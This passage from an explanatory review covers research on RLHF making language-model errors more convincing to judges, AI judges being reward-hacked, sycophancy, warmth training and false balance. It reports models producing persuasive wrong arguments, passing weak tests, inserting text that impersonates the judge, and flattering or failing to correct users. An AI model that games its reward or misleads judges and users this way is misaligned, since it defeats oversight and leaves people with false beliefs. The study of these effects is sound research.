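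In the example of the user's mistake, suppose that the gold model has learned from human judges and also scores agreement one unit higher. Training against a proxy that copies it perfectly raises the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 65% at β = 2, and the average gold score rises by 0.45 units. Plotted against KL divergence, the gold score would rise without a downturn while the share of answers that correct the user fell from 80% to 35%.

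Something like this may have happened in the story-writing experiment. In one run, 94% of the stories at the peak of the gold score began with the same line. Readers would presumably tire of that quickly, but the gold model compared stories in pairs, so a good opening line would help a story just as much even if hundreds of others had used it.

More data can make this blind spot worse. With more comparisons, the proxy imitates the judges more accurately, so the gold curve peaks later and higher. A developer can then train harder before seeing any warning, and the extra training reinforces every mistake the judges share. Detecting the damage requires an experiment in which someone knows the correct answers and compares them with what the judges approve.

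## Whether training on approval makes errors harder for people to catch

Wen and colleagues ran an experiment with people, using a reading task and a programming task, and concluded that training on approval makes a language model's mistakes harder to catch. Three researchers later found serious faults in the reading task. Judging how much of the conclusion still holds requires separating two claims.

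One claim is that training on approval leaves errors in place. A model might give 50 wrong answers in 100 both before and after training, because the reward never pushed it towards the right ones. The other claim is that training makes the remaining errors more convincing. If judges approve 20 of the 50 wrong answers before training and 33 of the 50 afterwards, the same amount of checking catches 17 mistakes instead of 30.

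The share of wrong answers that judges approve can rise even if no error becomes more convincing. Suppose a model gives 50 wrong answers. Thirty contain obvious mistakes, and judges approve 20% of them. The other 20 contain subtle mistakes, and judges approve 70% of them. Judges therefore approve 6 + 14 = 20 of the 50, or 40%. If training corrects 20 of the obvious mistakes, judges approve 2 + 14 = 16 of the remaining 30, or 53%. The rate rises even though judges approve fewer wrong answers in total. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

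### Judges with three minutes or ten

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of long passages with multiple-choice questions. Wen and colleagues kept two choices per question, the right answer and the most popular wrong one, and had a small version of Llama 2 pick one and argue for it. They trained it in two runs, one using a reward model trained on 8,525 human evaluations of arguments about such passages and the other using a reward model trained on 38,716 general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithm problems with about 34 tests each. For this task, they trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B and rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests.

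The judges were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training. An answer counted as approved if the judge was more than 50% confident in it.

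Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, but the judges' verdicts did:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training on the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than a coin toss.

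The first two rows also help show which answers got the extra approvals. Approving one more wrong answer adds one to both approvals and errors, while rejecting one more right answer adds an error and removes an approval. In programming, approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. With the task-specific reading reward, errors rose by 15.6 points and approvals by only 6.0. If correctness stayed the same, then of every 100 answers, judges approved about 11 more wrong ones and rejected about 5 more right ones, so training had not simply made every answer more persuasive.

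Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading runs and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible people do not explain it either. However, ten programmers is a small group, and each rate in the table's last row is based on only about 100 questions.

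### What the wrong answers looked like

The reading model also invented or misused evidence before training, but clumsily. One question was whether the Belphins, the rulers in a science fiction story, were robots or aliens. They were robots, but the model answered that they were aliens both before and after training, and quoted the story in support each time. A judge who read the argument from before training noticed that the quotation didn't support the answer, while a judge who read the one from after training wrote that it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct".

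The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, it defended the same choice throughout, and its errors were more often subtle ones about cause and effect.

In programming, a wrong program from the base model typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the judge's tests. This is roughly what training had rewarded, since the reward was based on simple tests too. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. For one problem, the base model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and its structure was clear enough for a judge to see that it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%. The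 judge could not follow it, so they wrote three tests and approved it when all three passed.

A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, did not help either. Wen and colleagues found that it did little better than guessing on the trained programming model, although probes of this kind had detected almost perfectly when another model was writing deliberately sabotaged code.

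### Rewarding correct answers instead

To test whether reinforcement learning of any kind makes answers more convincing, Wen and colleagues retrained the models with a reward for actual correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness increased, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that judges approved grew much less than under the original rewards. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

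On the reading task, this comparison makes the correctness reward look somewhat better than it was. The reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so the model had no reason to improve its arguments, and judges often said they were unsure. An unsure verdict counts as a rejection, so judges rejected some wrong answers because the model argued for them badly. The programming result is clearer, because the judges there became both more confident and better calibrated. On either task, a developer who tracked only approval would have seen little sign that the models had improved.

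### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They reran the reading task with the general reward and reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But within each run, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others, which suggests that it wasn't basing its answers on the story.

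The reason is in the published code, which cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage, before giving it to the language model. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions, and for 86–88% of them it answered no. The reward model received only the question, the two choices and the argument, without any of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

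The original paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the language model's inputs, even though that model received part of it, so a reader could not have worked out from the list which models were given any of the passage.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the experiment by giving both models the full story and replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in much longer texts. They also had the model reason before choosing an answer, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions to explain a system that marks whether each quotation really appears in the story. Accuracy now rose along with reward, from 49% to 72% over training, whereas the original model's accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

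A further run kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened stories and the reward model without access to them. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story mattered a great deal. Unlike in the original, though, accuracy didn't fall as reward rose. The new model or the new instructions must account for that difference, but Chandna and colleagues lacked the computing budget to find out which.

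#### What the repair did not test

The repaired experiment covers one of the three original runs, and no people judged its answers. It therefore provides direct evidence about whether errors remain, but only indirect evidence about whether they become more convincing. Chandna and colleagues count a run as exploiting the reward if reward rises while accuracy falls. But wrong answers can become more persuasive without accuracy falling, and in the original experiment accuracy hardly changed.

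The successful run reduced the share of wrong answers from 51% to 28%. Suppose, pessimistically, that the share of wrong answers judges approve rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original study with the general reward. Judges would then approve about 20 wrong answers in every 100 answers, down from about 24. Users would be better off, but each remaining mistake would be harder to catch. Only a new human study could show whether that happens.

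One of the original results also doesn't fit the diagnosis well. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct choices, the reading model became more accurate. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model could still learn something from the questions, the choices and the remaining text. Missing information would then only partly explain why accuracy did not improve under the learned rewards.

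The programming task had milder faults. The study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming effect, they write in the LessWrong version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, but they didn't repeat the programming experiment. They also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how far this study shows it happening in ordinary training.

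### The reply about hurried judges

Wen and colleagues replied in the same LessWrong post that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model. They argued that real judges short of time can't check every answer against a long article, and that earlier research on supervising AI had also used judges who lacked the full text. They defended the shortened stories by saying that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

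The point about judges has some force. An average adult needs about a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage, and these judges had three minutes. They had the story but still approved about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers, so in practice they were not so different from a judge without it. For many everyday requests, a reward model also has no source to check the reply against. When it scores a reply about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, it receives the question and the reply but no pharmacology reference or medical record. It may have learned some pharmacology from its training text, but it could not have learned an unfamiliar story that way.

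But this reward model could not look up even one quotation, which a hurried judge can do. In at least one of the earlier studies that the reply relies on, judges without the text had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. The judges' lack of time also does not justify hiding the story from the model answering the question. Without it, that model could seldom work out the right answer, so persuasion was almost the only skill it could learn.

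The reply also calls the flaws part of the design, whereas the paper presented its training as standard practice, in contrast to experiments with deliberately flawed rewards. A commenter on the post objected that neither he nor the papers citing the study had understood it that way. The reading result is sound and useful as a demonstration of what happens when the reward is assigned without access to the deciding evidence, but it is probably too high as an estimate of how much ordinary training misleads people.

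Together, the two studies suggest that the effect depends on whether the reward is assigned with access to the evidence that determines the correct answer. When it was assigned without access to the story, training produced better arguments for wrong answers, but with access, the model mostly learned to answer correctly.

### AI judges that see the whole problem

Later experiments tested whether having all the information is enough to catch errors. They used mathematics problems, which contain all the information needed to solve them, and AI judges instead of people.

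Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The original judge approved 65% of the wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the selection effect described earlier does not explain the increase. Rewarding correct answers instead left the approval rate flat.

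Judges that had played no part in the training also approved a larger share of wrong answers after it. A Llama judge's approval rate for wrong answers rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's rose from 76% to 92%. After training, all three judges approved 255 wrong answers that they had not all approved before, including 117 that none of them had approved. The results from the two outside judges are the closest parallel to the human study, where the people who were fooled did not provide the reward either.

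Zhou kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning at length. When the model could reason at length, it got most problems right, and the gap between approval and accuracy shrank from 74 points to about 9. In a repeat with a Gemma model, the effect appeared in three of five runs. The judge could solve 93% of the problems when it worked alone, so ignorance alone doesn't explain its failure. It approved wrong answers because it assessed the solution in front of it without first finding its own, which a developer can change.

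In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models for approval from eight AI judges, in twelve combinations, and found that stronger judges were harder to fool. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, while approval rose in all eleven combinations where Wang recorded it. The strongest judge's approval rate for the smaller model's wrong answers rose from 16% to 47%, while the other judges' rates ended between 76% and 99%. One solution that the strongest judge accepted was correct until the last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but gave the smaller one no clear gain, so the judges don't fully explain the smaller model's lack of progress.

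Both experiments used small models and easy problems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a much more capable Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Accuracy climbed to about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. The judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding a trained critic to argue against each solution delayed the decline.

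The tricks in that experiment would probably not fool many people. The trained model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, such as "The judge is convinced". Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Like the human judges, though, AI judges tend to err on the side of approval. In 14 of the 20 combinations that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, at least 70% of the judge's errors were approvals of wrong answers, which reward the model for its mistakes.

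So the judge that gives the reward must see the deciding evidence, be able to assess it, and actually do so. These results support the mechanism that Wen and colleagues proposed, but they don't show how strongly it affects people.

Two other studies come closer to human approval but measure something different. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, four kinds of misleading language also became much more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression. On political questions, they rose by about 4% to 10%. This is evidence of a more misleading style, but the study counted misleading language rather than errors that a judge missed.

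*RLHS* (2025) tested trained models with people in a short online shopping study. It compared ordinary RLHF with training on simulated hindsight, where feedback is given once the outcome of a decision is known. Participants did better with the model trained on hindsight and rated it higher once they knew how their purchase had turned out. Feedback given before the outcome therefore produced a worse model, but the comparison can't show whether it made the model's mistakes harder to spot.

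## Tact: when a gentle answer leaves the error standing

An answer can mislead a user without containing a false statement. If a user mentions a mistaken belief and the reply is kind, relevant and accurate but never brings up the mistake, the user goes away still holding the belief and may now think the chatbot agrees with it.

Tact here means choosing how to give an answer without changing its content. A tactful reply may open with sympathy, credit what the user got right or leave the bad news until the second sentence, but it still includes the bad news. After reading it, the user should be able to tell that the reply rejects their claim, even if they aren't persuaded. A researcher could test this by showing people the reply and asking whether it treats the claim as true, false or neither.

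### Four replies to one belief

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained several language models to sound warmer. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study gives the example of a common myth that coughing hard can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one might reply that coughing is "an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

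Suppose a man writes that his mother has heart disease and lives alone. He has told her to cough hard if she ever has a heart attack, and he finds it a comfort that she knows what to do. Here are four possible replies:

- Blunt correction: "That's wrong. Coughing doesn't stop a heart attack. She should call an ambulance."
- Tactful correction: "It must be a worry that she's on her own, and plenty of people have heard the same advice. Unfortunately it isn't true: coughing won't stop a heart attack. Please tell her to call an ambulance straight away instead."
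- Softened correction: "It must be a worry that she's on her own, and it's good that you have a plan. Opinions on coughing vary and it may not work for everyone, so you could mention it to her doctor at the next visit."
- Omitted correction: "It must be a worry that she's on her own, and it's good that you have a plan. Make sure she keeps her phone within reach, has a list of her medicines and gives a neighbour a key."

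Only the blunt and tactful corrections pass the test. The softened one wrongly suggests that opinions differ, so the son may conclude that coughing works for some people and leave the plan unchanged. The answer that omits the correction gives sound practical advice, but his mother may still spend the first minutes of a heart attack coughing instead of phoning for help.

Letting a mistake pass is sometimes fine. If the son had also misremembered the year of his mother's operation, correcting him would help nobody. The test matters for beliefs that the user has asked about or is likely to act on.

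### Why judges miss an omission

The tactful, softened and omitted replies all open with the same sympathy and suggest something sensible to do. A judge who doesn't know whether coughing works can see the kindness in all three, but can't see what the omitted reply leaves out, because that requires already knowing the missing fact and looking for it. Jain and colleagues' judges, who rated answers one sentence at a time, would have found little to mark in the omitted reply. By contrast, users could see the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

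The tactful correction also risks a lower rating than the other two replies because it contradicts the user. A judge who believes the myth will count the correction as an error, and one who is unsure may slightly favour the more agreeable reply, as people did in the comparison data described earlier.

Suppose judges who know the fact always prefer an answer that tactfully corrects the error to one that omits the correction, while the other judges pick the omission 60% of the time. If 30% of judges know the fact, the tactful correction wins 30 + 28 = 58% of comparisons. If only 10% know it, the correction wins 10 + 36 = 46%, and a reward model fitted to those picks will score the omission higher. The two answers tie when one judge in six knows the fact. That share is easy to reach for a well-known myth about heart attacks, but hard to reach for an interaction between two uncommon drugs.

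Automatic scorers of sycophancy can make the opposite mistake of treating kindness as giving in. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, gives three examples of warm replies that an older scorer flagged as sycophantic and its own AI judge cleared. One answers a recruiter who had told a candidate he was a shoo-in when there was no written offer. The reply first sympathises with the recruiter's "awkward spot", but still says that the promise did real harm and that the recruiter should admit the error to the candidate.

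*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) explains how such false alarms arise. Acknowledging the other person's view, finding common ground and hedging are ways of disagreeing well, but some measures of sycophancy penalize them. A developer who trained against such a measure would discourage tactful corrections along with flattery. To test whether a scorer responds to warmth or to the conclusion, *FIGS* uses 50 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and reasoning. In each pair, one reply reaches the conclusion that the facts support and the other simply endorses the user.

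### How often models object

The largest comparison of AI advice with human advice is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. They put 3,027 personal questions to 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and compared the answers with advice from newspaper columnists and top-voted Reddit comments. An AI judge recorded whether each answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

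The paper's headline result is that models endorsed users "49% more often than humans", and news reports have disagreed about what that means. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats the phrase in its text but gives the gaps in percentage points under its chart. The paper's own numbers show that the figure means percentage points. Among answers that took a clear side, people endorsed the user in 39% and models in 77% to 94%, with an average of about 87%. That is a gap of about 48 points, whereas a relative increase of 49% would have taken the models only to 58%.

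According to Stanford University (2026), the 49 figure also covers a set of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate is 0% by construction. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. A percentage increase can't be calculated from zero, but gaps of 48 and 51 percentage points average about 49.

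These rates leave out answers that took no clear side, which were the majority for people and models alike. The counts in the paper's 2025 preprint make it possible to put them back:

| Answers to the personal questions | People | Average of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorse the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly decline to endorse it | 19% | 3% |
| Neutral, or endorse it only by implication | 68% | 72% |

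Counted this way, the models endorsed users about twice as often as people did, but objected only about a sixth as often. Much of the difference therefore comes from objections the models didn't make. Some of the human objections may have been undeserved, since the comments that win votes on Reddit aren't always the fairest. But in the second set of posts, the models clearly missed some objections they should have made. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins. The top human comment explained that parks omit bins because they attract vermin, and that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the poster's "intention to clean up" and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

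### Trust in the model that approves

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in a dilemma and read a reply that told them they were in the right or in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to regard the user's actions as justified and the other to regard them as unjustified. They told both to be polite, respectful and empathic, so the two versions differed in verdict but not in intended manner.

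After the live chats, participants who had talked to the approving version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, where participants also wrote to the other person involved. In those messages, half of those who had read approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read criticism.

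Participants nonetheless trusted the approving model more. They rated its competence 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their trust in it but did not detectably reduce its effect on their judgment.

The approving chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, far less often than the critical one, but participants seem to have overlooked this. When they described the chatbot in their own words, 7% of those who got the approving version called it objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8% who said so of the critical version, according to the preprint.

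The live experiment shows that people who can't check a verdict on their own conduct give higher ratings to the favourable one, even when both are worded politely. It can't show that the favourable verdict was less accurate, because the researchers asked for conflicts in which either side might have a point, and the critical chatbot condemned the user whatever the story was. There was no neutral chatbot for comparison, so it is also unclear how much of the difference in ratings came from flattery and how much from criticism.

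### A warm correction against a cold one

One of the experiments, with 804 participants, also varied the tone of the replies. In one of its four dilemmas, a man announced his wife's pregnancy to his family at his brother's house, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. The neutral correction tells him he showed "a lack of consideration" and acted without thinking. The warm one says he was in the wrong and gives the same main reason, but promises honesty "as a friend would" and adds that he probably didn't mean to upset anyone. This comes close to comparing a blunt correction with a tactful one.

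The warm tone did not detectably weaken the correction. Across the four dilemmas, participants who read a warm correction rated themselves 0.15 points more in the right than those who read a neutral one, and were 0.12 points more willing to make amends. Neither difference is distinguishable from chance.

Warmth did seem to recover much of the goodwill that a correction costs. The regression results in the preprint give the lead of the approving reply over the correction in each style, in points on the rating scales:

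| Rating | Lead in a neutral style | Lead in a warm style |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Willingness to use the model again | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Trust in the model's integrity | 0.61 | −0.02 |

The change in trust is the best supported of the three, because Cheng and colleagues found no reliable interaction between warmth and verdict for the other two after adjusting for the number of outcomes tested. If the pattern holds, though, a developer who trains on approval has less reason to worry about corrections than the neutral column suggests, as long as the model delivers them kindly.

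Kindness may also help people accept a correction. The son who reads "That's wrong" may be too annoyed to take in the sentence about the ambulance. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* cites extensive research on the value of engaging with the other person's view when disagreeing. In the experiment with the four dilemmas, warm corrections changed minds no more than neutral ones did. That result doesn't add to the evidence for kindness, but it is evidence against the idea that a correction has to be harsh to work.

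Bluntness is not a sign of accuracy either. Over the same four dilemmas, replies that approved of the user's behaviour misled participants about as much in a neutral style as in a warm one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a model's style is unlikely to fix sycophancy. In Hosking and colleagues' study, assertive answers were less accurate than cautious ones.

### What happens when developers train for warmth

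Developers want their models to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI, in its published guidelines, asks for models that are "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic aims for a "warm relationship" with users. Training a model for warmth may change how it corrects mistakes, even though a person can be warm and still correct them.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models, ranging in size from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. The test questions covered trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

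The original models answered between 4% and 35% of questions wrongly, depending on the task. Warmth training added 8.6 percentage points to the error rate on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points, below the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, but shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. The warm models were therefore least reliable with sad or mistaken users, who may most need a correction.

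Retraining can damage a model in many ways, so the researchers tested several other explanations:

- General ability: the warm models did about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that the small Llama model lost 8.6 points on knowledge.
- Safety training: they refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- Length: warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for this left a gap of 7.0 points.
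- Retraining in general: three of the larger models, trained on the same conversations with replies rewritten in a cold style, ranged from 3 points more errors than the originals to 13 points fewer.

The warmth training used no judge or reward model. The models only imitated text, so the result suggests that a reward for warmth could reduce accuracy even if no judge ever preferred a false answer to a true one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and frankness often conflict in human conversation, and that models have learned this association. A simpler possibility is that some rewritten replies had lost their corrections. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals, but a sample of that size has a 36% chance of missing a fault that affects one rewrite in 50.

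#### A dispute over the cause

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that most of the accuracy loss came from retraining itself and little from warmth. They trained three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on a larger set of conversations from the same public collection. One version used warm rewrites of the replies and another used the originals. On the trivia, common falsehoods and medical questions, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points after training on the warm replies and 6.3 points after training on the originals.

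Both results may be right, for models of different sizes. The cold-style comparison covered only models with at least 32 billion parameters, and those largely kept their accuracy after retraining unless the replies were warm. Small models seem to lose accuracy after almost any retraining, as the small Llama model's drop in general knowledge also suggests. Neither study ran the other's control by training a large model on the untouched replies or a small one on the cold replies.

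Shi and colleagues also found that adding an emotional remark to a question made their models more honest in all six configurations they tried, but less accurate on medical reasoning in five of them. The untrained Llama model's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred distressed users to crisis services without answering their medical question.

#### Warmth where it fits

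The same researchers then tested whether a model can learn when to be warm. They had GPT-4o write 4,803 training replies in a tone suited to each kind of request: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when users pressed for agreement, and warm for emotional support. A second set answered the same requests warmly throughout. The table gives scores on an honesty test that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says it believes.

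| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone suited to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Training for uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, which complicates the paper's case that empathy is not to blame. Each model was more honest when trained to match its tone to the request instead, but two of the three were still less honest than before training. The comparison doesn't fully isolate tone, because a firm reply to a user who wants agreement may also differ from a warm one in what it concedes. On medical exam questions, the uniformly warm models scored 2 to 4 points higher than the others.

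Matching the tone to the request did not eliminate sycophancy. On a separate test, the Llama model still sided with the user's stated view more than 90% of the time. In a single preliminary run, Shi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with a reward centred on empathy. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse. They propose a reward that scores empathy and correctness together, but have not yet tested it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists.

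## Balance: when an even-handed answer misstates the evidence

A reply can include the truth and still mislead by presenting it as one of two equally good opinions. Suppose a mother asks whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. A chatbot replies that some parents and doctors believe it does, that health authorities disagree, and that she should weigh both views. Each statement is accurate and the reply sounds fair, but she may come away believing that nobody knows, when the science is settled and the vaccine does not cause autism.

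### Three meanings of balance

People who call an answer balanced may mean any of three things:

- Equal hearing: the answer presents each side's case, at similar length and in a similar tone.
- Equal approval: people on both sides find the answer acceptable.
- Due weight: the answer gives each claim the confidence that its evidence warrants.

In a dispute over values, giving each view due weight, giving both sides an equal hearing and writing something both camps can accept all lead to the same answer. Suppose a student asks whether the state should ever execute murderers, and everyone agrees about deterrence, cost and the risk of killing an innocent person. Some people would still think that certain murderers deserve to die, and others that the state must never kill. No evidence favors either conviction, so an answer that gives them due weight will set out both equally, and both camps can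 accept it.

These three kinds of balance lead to different answers about whether the vaccine causes autism. An equal hearing means giving half the reply to the vaccine's critics. Equal approval means using wording those critics can accept, such as "the debate continues". Due weight means saying that the vaccine doesn't cause autism, perhaps with a sentence on why people came to think it did.

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a taxonomy of bias in news, explains false balance as misapplying a rule for opinions to facts. Its example is a commentator who accepted that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii but thought it fine for others to keep questioning whether he was. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken describes a conflict in science journalism between presenting diverse viewpoints and presenting the most reliable testimony.

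### What a judge can see on the page

A judge who knows nothing about vaccines can still notice that a reply gives only one side. But only someone who already knows the evidence can tell that a reply gives one side too much weight or omits a correction. So this judge can reward a reply for treating the sides equally or offending nobody, but not for weighting them according to the evidence.

Even one-sidedness is harder to see than this suggests. In *Differential Bias*, Palomino, Potthast and colleagues (2022) showed crowdworkers two texts on the same topic, each made of four short arguments, and asked which was more biased or whether they were equal. Without help, the workers were right 38% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. When one text argued a single side and the other was evenly split, they were right about half the time. Accuracy rose to 64% when workers first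 labelled each argument as for or against and the screen coloured it to match. The texts were random collections of arguments, with no wording to mark the two sides. Chatbot replies usually include such wording, like "supporters say" and "critics argue", which probably makes balance easier to recognise.

Journalists have long used balance the way an uninformed judge would. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (Terzian, 2025) traces the habit partly to short deadlines and patchy scientific knowledge. A reporter who can't tell which of two sources is right can quote both, and balance becomes what earlier researchers called a "surrogate for validity checks". Someone with a minute and a half to compare two answers is under similar pressure.

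### The cost of implying 50%

The Brier score measures the error of a stated probability. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. Suppose the evidence supports a claim at 95%, meaning that about 95 of every 100 claims with evidence this strong are true. An answer that states 95% scores 0.05² = 0.0025 if the claim is true and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it is false. Its expected score is

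0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475

An answer that implies 50% scores 0.25 either way, more than five times as much. In general, if the evidence supports probability p and the answer states q,

expected score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) term is uncertainty that no answer could remove. The (q − p)² term is the penalty for misstating the evidence, which here is 0.45² = 0.2025.

The even-handed answer may still look more careful. "Studies have reached different conclusions, so it's worth considering both views" sounds more thoughtful than "This is very probably true", although judges also like an assertive tone, which favors the second. The even-handed answer also never fails badly, whereas the accurate answer scores 0.9025 on one claim in 20, and people may remember that failure.

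Overstating the evidence worsens the score much less in this example. An answer that called the claim certain would have an expected Brier score of 0.05, almost as good as the accurate answer's. The logarithmic penalty used to fit reward models is harsher, and would be infinite if a claim stated as certain turned out false. But its expected value is also lower for an answer of 95% (0.20) than for one of 50% (0.69).

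When the evidence makes a claim 60% likely, an even-handed answer that implies 50% scores 0.25 and an accurate one scores 0.24, where lower is better. Implying 50% therefore does almost no harm when the evidence is mixed, but it does steadily more as the evidence becomes lopsided.

### How readers respond to false balance

The calculation assumes that readers take a two-sided answer to mean 50%. Research on climate reporting shows what they actually take from it.

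The best-known cases come from climate journalism. Grimes (2019) notes in *A dangerous balancing act* that the media gave denial roughly as much coverage as the scientific consensus. In 2018 a local BBC radio station planned a debate on the question "Is climate change real?" between a Green Party campaigner and a denier. The campaigner refused to take part, and the station went ahead with a replacement. Terzian also discusses a political example from the 2019 British election, when the Conservatives said they were building 40 new hospitals. The BBC's own fact-checkers concluded that they weren't, but its main television bulletin simply set the claim against the opposition's rebuttal.

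Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, measured the effect of an even-handed article on 714 Americans. The article quoted scientists who had found that humans are warming the planet, then others who rejected this. Participants estimated what share of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. The true figure was about 97%.

| What participants read | Average estimate |
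|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.9% |
| The balanced article | 63.5% |
| An explanation of false balance, then the article | 70.0% |
| A statement of the 97% consensus, then the article | 86.1% |
| Both the explanation and the statement, then the article | 83.9% |

The balanced article lowered participants' estimate of the consensus by 5.4 points, which only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). It had no significant effect on their own acceptance of human-caused warming, their trust in scientists or their support for climate policy. So a single balanced article did not persuade readers that the evidence was even. But participants who read no article already underestimated the consensus by 28 points, and years of similar coverage may have contributed.

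Stating the consensus had a much larger effect. People who read the statement gave estimates 17 points higher than those who read nothing, even though they then read the balanced article. Some of this may be recall, since the statement contained the number participants had to estimate. Nobody read the statement without the article, so the experiment can't show how much of the statement's effect the article undid.

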